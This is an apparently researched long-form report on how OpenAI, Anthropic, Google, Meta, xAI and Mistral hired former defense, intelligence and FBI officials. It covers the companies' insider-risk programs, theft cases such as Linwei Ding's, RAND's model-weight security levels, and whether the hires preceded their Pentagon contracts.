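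Anthropic has relied heavily on industry veterans to sell and deploy Claude. Ramasamy, the executive who gave the sworn statement about Claude, spent six years at AWS overseeing AI projects for government customers, some of them classified, before joining Anthropic in 2025. He built the team that brings Claude to defense and intelligence agencies and worked on the company's 2025 Pentagon contract. He learned how classified systems work while employed by a supplier and did not have a career in the agencies that use them.

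Teresa Carlson became Anthropic's first global head of public sector in July 2026, as *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head* (Petersen, 2026) reports. She ran federal sales at Microsoft for most of the 2000s, then founded AWS's public sector business, which won the CIA cloud contract in 2013. She later worked at the software company Splunk and founded a policy institute at the investment firm General Catalyst. She probably knows more about selling software to U.S. government agencies than any of the former officials do.

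Anthropic hired Carlson after the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk that March and before a federal judge overturned the designation in August. The timing suggests that Anthropic had not given up on government customers. Her title is global, however, so she could also have been building business with other governments during the dispute.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in their hiring than job titles suggest, because both wanted people who understood how the government buys technology. People can learn this in government or at a company that sells to it. OpenAI put Larson, a former Pentagon official who had also spent years at Palantir and Anduril, in charge of government sales. Anthropic chose people from Amazon who had spent years dealing with officials.

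### Google, Meta, xAI and Europe

Google had a national security policy team before ChatGPT existed. LaRossa's job there was to maintain "a robust relationship" with the security agencies, according to Executive Women in Government's biography *Connie LaRossa* (2022). Her later move to OpenAI suggests that the frontier companies compete for the same fairly small group of people. Josh Marcuse also did earlier strategy work at Google, and retired commanders sit on the board of its subsidiary. Google's ties to former officials are therefore older than OpenAI's, and many of the staff involved worked on cloud services as well as AI.

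Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* notes that Meta offers its Llama models to defense partners. This arrangement requires fewer people on the company's side because Meta publishes the models' weights, so a contractor can download a model and run it on its own accredited system. Meta does not need to send cleared engineers or negotiate with each agency, but it gives up most of its ability to see how anyone uses the model.

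In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, which had sold rockets and satellites to the military for years. SpaceX had already hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired Air Force general who once led the command responsible for defending North America. He worked on its military satellite business, so his hiring is weak evidence about xAI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and the AI startup Reflection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Google had reached its own agreement that week. It is not documented who negotiated for SpaceX.

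In Europe, the French developer Mistral has an agreement to supply its models to France's armed forces. Its best-known recruit from government is Cédric O, a former digital minister who became an adviser and shareholder. He falls outside the definition of a former security official because his ministry dealt with the domestic technology industry. Much less is documented about the people who handle Mistral's defense work, including whether any came from the French military or intelligence services, than about the careers of OpenAI's staff. Burke counted only OpenAI's recruits, and the Revolving Door Project lists only people from the Biden administration, so both could miss former military officials hired by a European company.

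## Intelligence and FBI veterans in company security

Former officials in company security, unlike their colleagues in policy and sales, try to keep people from stealing the company's technology, above all the model weights. Training methods, chip designs and records of failed experiments are also worth stealing, and an employee can take some of that information out of the building by remembering it.

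### Stolen files, a hidden recorder and false identities

The best-documented theft took place at Google and involved confidential files rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began taking the files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Hals (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, reports that they covered the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large models, including chip blueprints. By April 2023, Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

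According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which kept Google from noticing for more than a year. When Google caught an upload in December 2023, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found out about them after he resigned, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. While he was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building in the United States.

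A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four Chinese investment entities.

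The case is therefore mainly evidence about Google's defenses in 2022 and 2023, which a disorganized thief got past for a year. It is poor evidence of spying by the Chinese state, though people often cite it for that.

The more recent case is at OpenAI, where in October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI fired him, according to the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he was in regular contact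 with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these accusations, but if they are true, he was after the executives' plans more than the company's models.

Anthropic described other threats in the filing it made before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It said people had already sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees, Constantin reports.

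Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings because investors can sue over an omission. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The warning about pressure on staff could be there only as a precaution. The sentence about false identities deserves more weight because it reports something that has happened, though Anthropic did not say how often or who was responsible. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs, mostly to earn wages for their government.

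Recruiting a real employee usually takes longer. According to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, former FBI counterintelligence operative Eric O'Neill said an approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and seldom begins with a request for secrets. The warning signs he listed include a relationship that moves unusually fast and requests to meet influential colleagues.

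### How an insider-risk program works

Insider risk is the danger that employees or contractors will leak, steal or sabotage, willingly or under pressure. The US government began requiring formal programs against it in 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Companies have borrowed a good deal from those programs.

The work starts with vetting. The company checks that applicants are who they say they are, that they did the jobs on their résumés and that the person who turns up for work is the person it interviewed. Intelligence agencies also ask about debts, foreign contacts and relatives abroad, and the CIA gives applicants lie detector tests. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that security specialists have suggested financial checks and even lie detectors for AI companies.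 A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

Next, the company limits what each person can access, as the agencies do with their "need to know" rule. Another borrowed practice is the two-person rule, which the military uses to keep anyone from handling a nuclear weapon alone. Anthropic said in 2025 that access to its model weights required a second person's approval. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so copying them at a limited speed would take a thief a long time and give staff more chance to notice.

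Monitoring software catches some of what those limits miss. One type collects security logs from across the company, another detects sensitive files leaving it, and a third tracks each person's usual activity and raises an alert when it changes. An engineer who downloads a thousand documents at 3 a.m. from a project that isn't hers would probably set off all three. Ding's use of the notes app shows how someone can avoid setting off an alert.

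Most alerts are false, because spies are rare. Suppose a company of 5,000 people employs five spies, and its software flags four of them along with 1% of everyone else. Investigators then have to look into 54 people, 50 of whom are not spies.

Former agents are probably most useful for sorting the 4 from the 50. They have interviewed people who lie professionally, and they know how to compare a story with badge records and travel dates before confronting anyone. Google's investigator might have caught Ding's first uploads by checking his whole history in December 2023 instead of accepting a signed statement. Company investigators can search work laptops and accounts but cannot get a warrant or tap a phone, so a serious case goes to the FBI. FBI veterans know what evidence the bureau needs and how an amateur can spoil it.

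The last step is to respond. The company can cut off the suspect's access, dismiss them, call the police or, in some cases, leave everything as it is for a while so that investigators can see whom the suspect contacts. Waiting is a standard counterintelligence technique, but it is dangerous when the suspect can reach something that takes an hour to copy. The company should then fix whatever made the theft possible.

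### The recruits

OpenAI's best-known hire here is Aristedes Mahairas, who ran the FBI's cyber and special operations division in New York and became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, but Constantin's account of that report gives no names or numbers for those recruits or for Anthropic's "internal risk" staff. The CIA recruits could be investigators, analysts of foreign hacking groups or managers of bodyguards, jobs with very different amounts of power.

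OpenAI advertised for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, Huxiu reports. In early 2024 it had asked for three years' experience for a non-senior insider-risk investigator and offered $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic's job advertisements describe internal-risk staff who conduct sensitive interviews with employees and a separate threat-intelligence engineer who tracks hacking groups that might attack the company.

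Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment data, counted these hires for Reuters, and Ma gives the totals:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

The trend is fairly clear, but Revelio counted people in "counterintelligence functions," some of whom may never have worked for a government. The companies also grew fast over those years, which would have raised the numbers somewhat anyway.

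OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, has a different background from Mahairas. He joined in October 2024 from Palantir, where he had worked for about a decade and risen to the same job. He learned to protect secret data at a supplier, by detecting intrusions and building controls, though by his own account some of his work before Palantir was in government and intelligence. Jason Clinton, who became Anthropic's security chief in 2023, came from Google. Both companies therefore chose people from the technology industry to secure their computers, and recruited from the agencies chiefly to deal with people and buildings.

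Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) argues that AI companies are hiring intelligence veterans because their market values are under threat and contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies look like lifelines. That explains the hiring of salespeople better than the hiring of investigators, but the commercial and security motives overlap. A contractor with approval to hold classified material must run an insider-threat program under a named senior official, so a company that wants classified work needs someone like Mahairas even if nobody is spying on it. Still, Anthropic more than doubled its counterintelligence hiring in the year when the government was trying to stop using its products, which suggests that fear of theft was the larger motive there.

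A former agent who has worked alongside military investigators may also get more help from the government, because they know whom to contact. Military investigators say they are helping technology companies guard against spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*.

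Security chiefs have less authority over their own bosses. O'Neill told *Fortune* that by the time a security professional raises concerns about someone close to an executive, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen." Huxiu notes that security staff have no veto in such cases.

### Tented spaces, closed buildings and shared code

OpenAI has divided its offices into what it calls tented spaces, with turnstiles between areas and different access rules for different meeting rooms. A tent, like a compartment in intelligence work, is a list of people who may know about a project. Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that is closed to other employees, and that even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

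OpenAI used tents, an intelligence agency method, before Mahairas, an FBI veteran, arrived in August 2025 to run corporate security. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had used them in 2024 while developing its o1 model. Employees working on o1 had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in a shared area. OpenAI tightened its rules further after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to the same report.

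Physical security did little to protect OpenAI's code, most of which sat in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job, five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters in a story carried by AsiaOne. Staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now read through it quickly.

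OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents.

In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got into the shared store. Starting from a bug in OpenAI's public discussion forum, they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the code in less than 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped. Vetting and interviewing employees would not have prevented this, because every employee involved was innocent.

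OpenAI has assigned most of the repair work to engineers. One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the company said in November it would bring in outside researchers from Cathedral Systems for a security sprint.

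### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the RAND Corporation published in May 2024, provides the usual standard for this work. RAND's chief executive at the time was Jason Matheny, the former Anthropic trustee. The report sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | What that attacker might spend |
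|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. That is the best argument for recruiting from those agencies. A company can buy what it needs for SL2 from ordinary security vendors, but few people outside government know what methods a state uses to get something it badly wants.

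The companies' published positions are hard to compare because only Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for future models, and the framework does not say which level Google has reached.

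In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard, one step above the AI Safety Level 2 that applied to its early government models. The standard covers threats from criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes governments that specifically target Anthropic, as well as insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic added the exclusion for those insiders shortly before the standard took effect. It therefore promised less protection against insiders than SL3, and its "internal risk" recruits are working on a gap the company had acknowledged. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view of SL5 as an example of protection that a company cannot achieve alone. In its latest statement, to the *Financial Times* in November, Anthropic mentioned strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk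 monitoring but did not specify a security level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires "High" security controls for models with dangerous capabilities and describes those controls in general terms. xAI said in August 2025 that it could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical information, which roughly matches RAND's SL3. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to restrict its riskiest models to a small group of experts. None of the three companies specified a RAND security level.

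A handful of Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI in only three days with the help of a rival's AI model, which makes AI companies' similar claims that they can stop criminal gangs look optimistic. However, the researchers did not reach any model weights, and RAND's security levels apply to weights.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In a 2023 internal memo, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign governments. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and *The Information* reported that the reason was alleged leaking.

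Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had shared the memo with colleagues and, after a serious security incident, with some board members. According to him, the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. When OpenAI fired him, he said, someone told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again. He described the leak as a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public.

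OpenAI told *The New York Times* the following month that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation." The company disputed his description of its security, saying it had dealt with the 2023 break-in to its messaging system and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides agree that he warned about security, and he doesn't deny sending a document outside the company. They disagree about whether the memo counted against him. OpenAI has not released its records of the dismissal, so outsiders have only his memory of a conversation and a spokesperson's denial. Later reports of years of staff warnings make his complaint about security more believable, but they don't establish why he was dismissed.

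Former intelligence and FBI officials are unlikely to have been behind the dismissal, which came two months before Nakasone joined the board and more than a year before Mahairas arrived. However, OpenAI was already advertising for an insider-risk investigator. The case also shows that a company can consider an employee a leaker when he sees himself as a whistleblower.

### What these programs cost employees

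Foreign-born staff probably bear the largest share of the burden. Katrina Mulligan estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's research team are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Two days after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the conservative site HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The headline casts suspicion on thousands of workers because one engineer was accused.

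Some of the worry about foreign employees is reasonable, because a government can threaten an employee's parents if they live under its rule. But nationality is a bad way to find spies. Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Aldrich Ames at the CIA, who did some of the worst damage in either agency's history, were both born in America and had passed their agencies' vetting. Intelligence agencies employ almost no foreigners, so their veterans have little practice protecting a workplace where half the researchers come from abroad. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022, partly because it had made researchers of Chinese descent feel like suspects.

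OpenAI and Anthropic have defended their programs in general terms. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance." In the replies that Constantin quotes, neither company explains how it keeps vetting from turning into suspicion based on citizenship. They could publish how many people they investigate and dismiss, broken down by citizenship, without revealing anything useful to a spy.

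Secrecy inside the company also slows research. One person told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that under OpenAI's tents "you either had everything or nothing." A researcher outside the tent may spend weeks on a problem that someone inside has already solved. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks companies will not accept much of this slowdown. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security," even to keep out America's greatest adversaries. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, responded to the wider criticism by saying the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program "identifying risks and responding decisively."

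Monitoring is hardest to reconcile with whistleblowing. Gathering documents for a regulator looks much the same on a computer as gathering them for a competitor, and the software will flag both. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has fired three researchers after leak investigations. OpenAI says its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and in 2024 it dropped exit terms that had barred departing staff from criticizing it. Anthropic's safety policy lets staff report anonymously that the company is breaking its own rules.

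California's law on frontier AI added some legal protection in 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. The law also requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. It would not clearly protect an engineer in another department, or anyone who sent a document to outside researchers for advice, as Aschenbrenner says he did.

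## Whether the hires came before the defense contracts

Most of the former security officials at OpenAI arrived after the company had changed its rules and signed its first defense deals, which suggests that those officials did not lead it into defense work. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each put a former NSC official in a policy job well before changing their rules, so some of the hiring came before the turn to defense.

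The table gives the main dates for five companies. "Partnership" covers any announced cooperation with the Pentagon or a defense contractor, paid or unpaid.

| Company | Change of usage policy | First defense partnerships | First large defense contract | Main security hires and appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jan 2024: drops ban on "military and warfare" | 2023: DARPA cybersecurity contest; Dec 2024: Anduril | June 2025: up to $200 million | 2021: Makanju, Hurd; Feb 2024: Mulligan; June 2024: Nakasone; Aug 2024: Baker; July 2025: Larson; Aug 2025: Mahairas |
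| Anthropic | June 2024: exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis | 2023: DARPA contest; Nov 2024: Palantir and Amazon | July 2025: up to $200 million | By Aug 2023: Sellitto; 2023: Matheny; June 2025: Fontaine; 2025 or later: Chhabra; Aug 2025: advisory council |
| Google | Feb 2025: drops 2018 weapons pledge | Sept 2017: Project Maven | Dec 2022: share of a $9 billion cloud contract; July 2025: up to $200 million for AI | 2020: Marcuse; by May 2022: LaRossa; May 2023: former commanders on subsidiary's board |
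| Meta | Nov 2024: opens Llama to US defense agencies | Nov 2024: contractors using Llama | None known on this scale | April 2025: Powell McCormick |
| xAI | No documented change | None documented before its contract | July 2025: up to $200 million | None documented before its contract |

### OpenAI from January 2024 to June 2025

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The company then rewrote the page, keeping a rule against developing or using weapons but removing "military and warfare," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Spokesperson Niko Felix first said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember, then added in a later email that it wanted to pursue some national security uses, including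 cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said more directly at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16 that many people had thought the "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out work that OpenAI wanted to see done. The company was helping DARPA run a contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, and had begun talking to the government about preventing suicide among veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

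DARPA had announced that contest in 2023, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI was cooperating with a Pentagon agency while its rules still prohibited military uses. The Pentagon was also experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft that year, according to a *Wired* report summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. So when OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024, it was partly bringing them into line with what it and Microsoft, its largest investor, were already doing.

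The new wording allowed much more than cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support a military's operations as long as it stayed out of narrowly defined weapons development. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command system that directs it.

Katrina Mulligan joined OpenAI to run national security partnerships one month after it rewrote the policy. Companies rarely recruit a senior official in four weeks, so OpenAI was probably already talking to her when it made the change. If management had decided in late 2023 to seek government work, that decision would explain both the hire and the policy change, and their order would matter little.

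Paul Nakasone joined the board five months after the change, and Sasha Baker joined the policy staff two months later, in August 2024. That same month, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer defense and intelligence agencies AI services that included OpenAI's GPT-4 in classified environments. By October, OpenAI had also signed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*).

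The partnership with Anduril followed eleven months later, on December 4, 2024. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks so that Anduril's systems could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Such systems protect soldiers, but they are hard to describe as unrelated to weapons. Suchman had anticipated this kind of case. The next month, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said it would use OpenAI's models for national security research, The Washington Times reported.

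OpenAI won its Pentagon contract on June 16, 2025, seventeen months after the policy change. Two weeks earlier, Mulligan had told a conference in Washington that she was working on a project with the Defense Department. She was probably involved in the deal, but nobody has shown that OpenAI needed her to win it. Joseph Larson arrived in July, too late to help win the contract.

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the contract differently. The Pentagon's announcement put "warfighting" first, while OpenAI mentioned health care for service members and their families, the handling of purchasing data, and cyber defense. OpenAI added that every use had to comply with its usage policies, which by then no longer mentioned warfare.

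### Makanju and Sellitto

Makanju is herself a former security official. She worked at the Pentagon on policy toward the states of the former Yugoslavia, became chief of staff for European and NATO policy, and later served as the NSC's Russia director and an adviser to Vice President Biden. After leaving government, she worked at SpaceX and Facebook, then joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*.

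That makes her more likely than Mulligan or Nakasone to have helped end the ban. She was a senior executive when OpenAI made the decision, and she understood how the Pentagon worked. But OpenAI kept the ban for at least two years after hiring her, and throughout Will Hurd's time on the board. A vice president of global affairs would also normally explain a controversial rule to journalists, whoever had proposed it. OpenAI has not said who proposed the change.

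Michael Sellitto held a similar position at Anthropic. He directed cybersecurity policy on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2018, after working for two deputy secretaries of state, and then helped set up Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, according to CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*. (CNAS is Richard Fontaine's think tank, where Sellitto is an adjunct fellow.)

Sellitto's start date is less certain. The Org's *Michael Sellitto*, a page on a website that compiles company organization charts, gives June 2022. Firmer evidence comes from August 2023, when Chatterjee (2023) quoted him in *Politico* as Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security policy. He had therefore joined at least ten months before Anthropic announced its first exceptions for intelligence work, and perhaps two years before.

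Sellitto's job was to study how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), a conference biography. Anthropic therefore had a senior employee thinking about national security before it had a product for the military or intelligence agencies. He may have persuaded colleagues that national security work was worthwhile, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic hired him because its founders already thought AI would matter to national security.

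Both companies employed former NSC staff in policy jobs early on and later added people with experience in defense procurement. That order would make sense if a company first wanted to understand Washington and then decided to sell to the government, but the dates alone cannot rule out that early recruits gradually changed the company's mind about selling.

### Anthropic's sequence

Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis on June 26, 2024. The same announcement said that two of its models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were available in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic had therefore changed its terms and gained a way to sell to these agencies at least four months before the Palantir partnership of November 7.

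On June 5, 2025, eleven months after the exceptions, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, its models for classified work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. The Pentagon announced its $200 million agreement with Anthropic on July 14. Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic said at the time that the company's first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier.

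Fontaine, the advisory council and Tarun Chhabra all arrived too late to be the reason Anthropic got into defense work, though Chhabra could have influenced the July contract.

Fontaine and the council might have influenced Anthropic's later plan to let agencies use Claude for cyber operations and intelligence recommendations. Axios reported the plan in October 2025, after they had arrived. But the order is uncertain, because a source told Axios that Anthropic had been thinking about the changes "for months." If Anthropic began considering them in the spring, the council did not yet exist.

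### Google, Meta and xAI

Judged by dates alone, Google is the strongest case that former officials had influence. Its public sector subsidiary announced a board of retired commanders who were to have a say in applying the AI principles. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance 21 months later, on February 4, 2025.

But the pledge belonged to the parent company, where those directors had no vote, and no reporting shows that they asked for its removal. By then, Google had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon for more than two years, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all announced defense work in the previous three months. Vanessa Moran, an employee who quit in August 2025, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Google's turn toward military work had left her "despondent." She thought the company had stopped even trying to tell employees that it was following its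 principles.

At Meta, Dina Powell McCormick joined the board too late to influence the opening of Llama to defense agencies as a director.

xAI is more useful for testing whether hires bring in contracts. It won an agreement in July 2025 with the same ceiling as OpenAI's, from the same Pentagon office, without any documented recruit comparable to Mulligan, Baker or Nakasone. Some less prominent former official may have worked on the bid, and Elon Musk hardly needed introductions. He ran SpaceX, a major military supplier, and had spent the early months of 2025 working in the Trump administration. So xAI got its contract without famous recruits, though certainly not without access.

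### What the rival explanations predict

Besides the hires, at least four other factors could explain the turn to defense: government demand, competition among the companies, revenue and the founders' convictions. The explanations overlap, but they predict different patterns.

Companies with very different staffs moved at close to the same time, around when agencies started offering work, as would be expected if government demand was the main cause. The Pentagon created a task force on generative AI in August 2023, five months before OpenAI changed its policy, as The Information noted when it covered the change. Larson helped set up that task force two years before OpenAI hired him to supply such models to the government.

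At first, however, the department was interested in AI but cautious about spending on it. Kathleen Hicks, its second-ranking official, warned in November 2023 that most available systems were not "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts with about 320 companies over the two years after ChatGPT's release, an average of about $2 million per company. That was only 20% more than in 2021 and 2022. Fortune also reported that much of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests in November 2024.

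Demand then grew quickly. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make more use of AI. Within months of taking office, President Trump issued his own orders to speed up adoption, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made flexible agreements the preferred way to buy software. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office presented its contracts as a way to bring several leading companies into the department at once (CDAO 2025). All four suppliers got the same contract ceiling, which looks more like the result of a buyer's plan than of each company's separate networking.

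Pentagon demand alone doesn't explain the contracts, though. The Pentagon also wanted Google's help in 2018, and Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested. Semafor noted in January 2024 that Silicon Valley as a whole had become more willing to work with the military by the time OpenAI changed its policy.

Competition would explain why several companies moved so close together. Meta opened Llama to defense agencies on November 4, 2024, Anthropic announced its Palantir deal three days later, OpenAI followed with Anduril on December 4, and Google dropped its pledge two months after that. Each company could tell hesitant employees that its rivals were already doing this work. But deals like Anthropic's take longer than three days to negotiate, and Biden's memorandum had encouraged all of the companies in October. Competition is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's policy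 change in January 2024, before the others had moved. OpenAI may have been watching its partner Microsoft, which could already sell OpenAI's models to customers that OpenAI's rules kept it from serving.

Founders who believed that democracies needed powerful AI to defend themselves would have accepted government work even when it paid badly, and would probably have set some limits on it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both published essays in 2024 arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic fits this explanation better than OpenAI. It made exceptions for intelligence work when it could have earned very little from it, and in 2026 it gave up Pentagon business rather than drop two of its limits. The explanation is still hard to test, because a founder who mainly wanted contracts would also have had reason to write the same essays.

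If the hires caused the companies' turn to defense work, policy changes and contracts should have followed their arrival, and the companies that recruited most heavily should have done better. The evidence for the first is mixed, because Makanju and Sellitto came early but almost everyone else came late. The evidence for the second is weak, because xAI and OpenAI received the same contract ceiling. Burke argues that the hires benefited the companies, but his account starts with the January 2024 policy change and then lists the recruits who followed.

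Even if access won the contracts, the companies had ways to gain it besides hiring former officials. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees gave about 60% more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

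The hires most plausibly helped carry out a decision that management had already made. Mulligan and Baker could tell OpenAI which offices had money and what terms they would accept, which may have saved the company months. The effect was probably not large. Anthropic, whose salespeople came mostly from Amazon, got a Pentagon contract thirteen months after making its policy exceptions, four months faster than OpenAI did after dropping its ban. The comparison is rough because Anthropic started later, when the Pentagon was keener to buy.

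### What the contracts were worth

Burke suggests that OpenAI turned to the military to help cover its enormous losses. The Information also pointed out in January 2024 that the new policy could open a "lucrative market." If revenue was the motive, the contracts should be large compared with the companies' other income, or at least lead to something large.

Each 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if spread evenly over two years. OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning its recent sales projected over a full year, had reached $10 billion by June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025), so the contract could have added about 1%. The same amount is just under 2% of annualized revenue for Anthropic, which put its total at more than $5 billion in August 2025. It is about 0.025% of the roughly $400 billion that Google's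 parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025.

xAI is the exception. It reportedly expected about $500 million of revenue in 2025, which would make $100 million a year a fifth of its business. The revenue explanation is strongest for the company with the fewest documented security hires.

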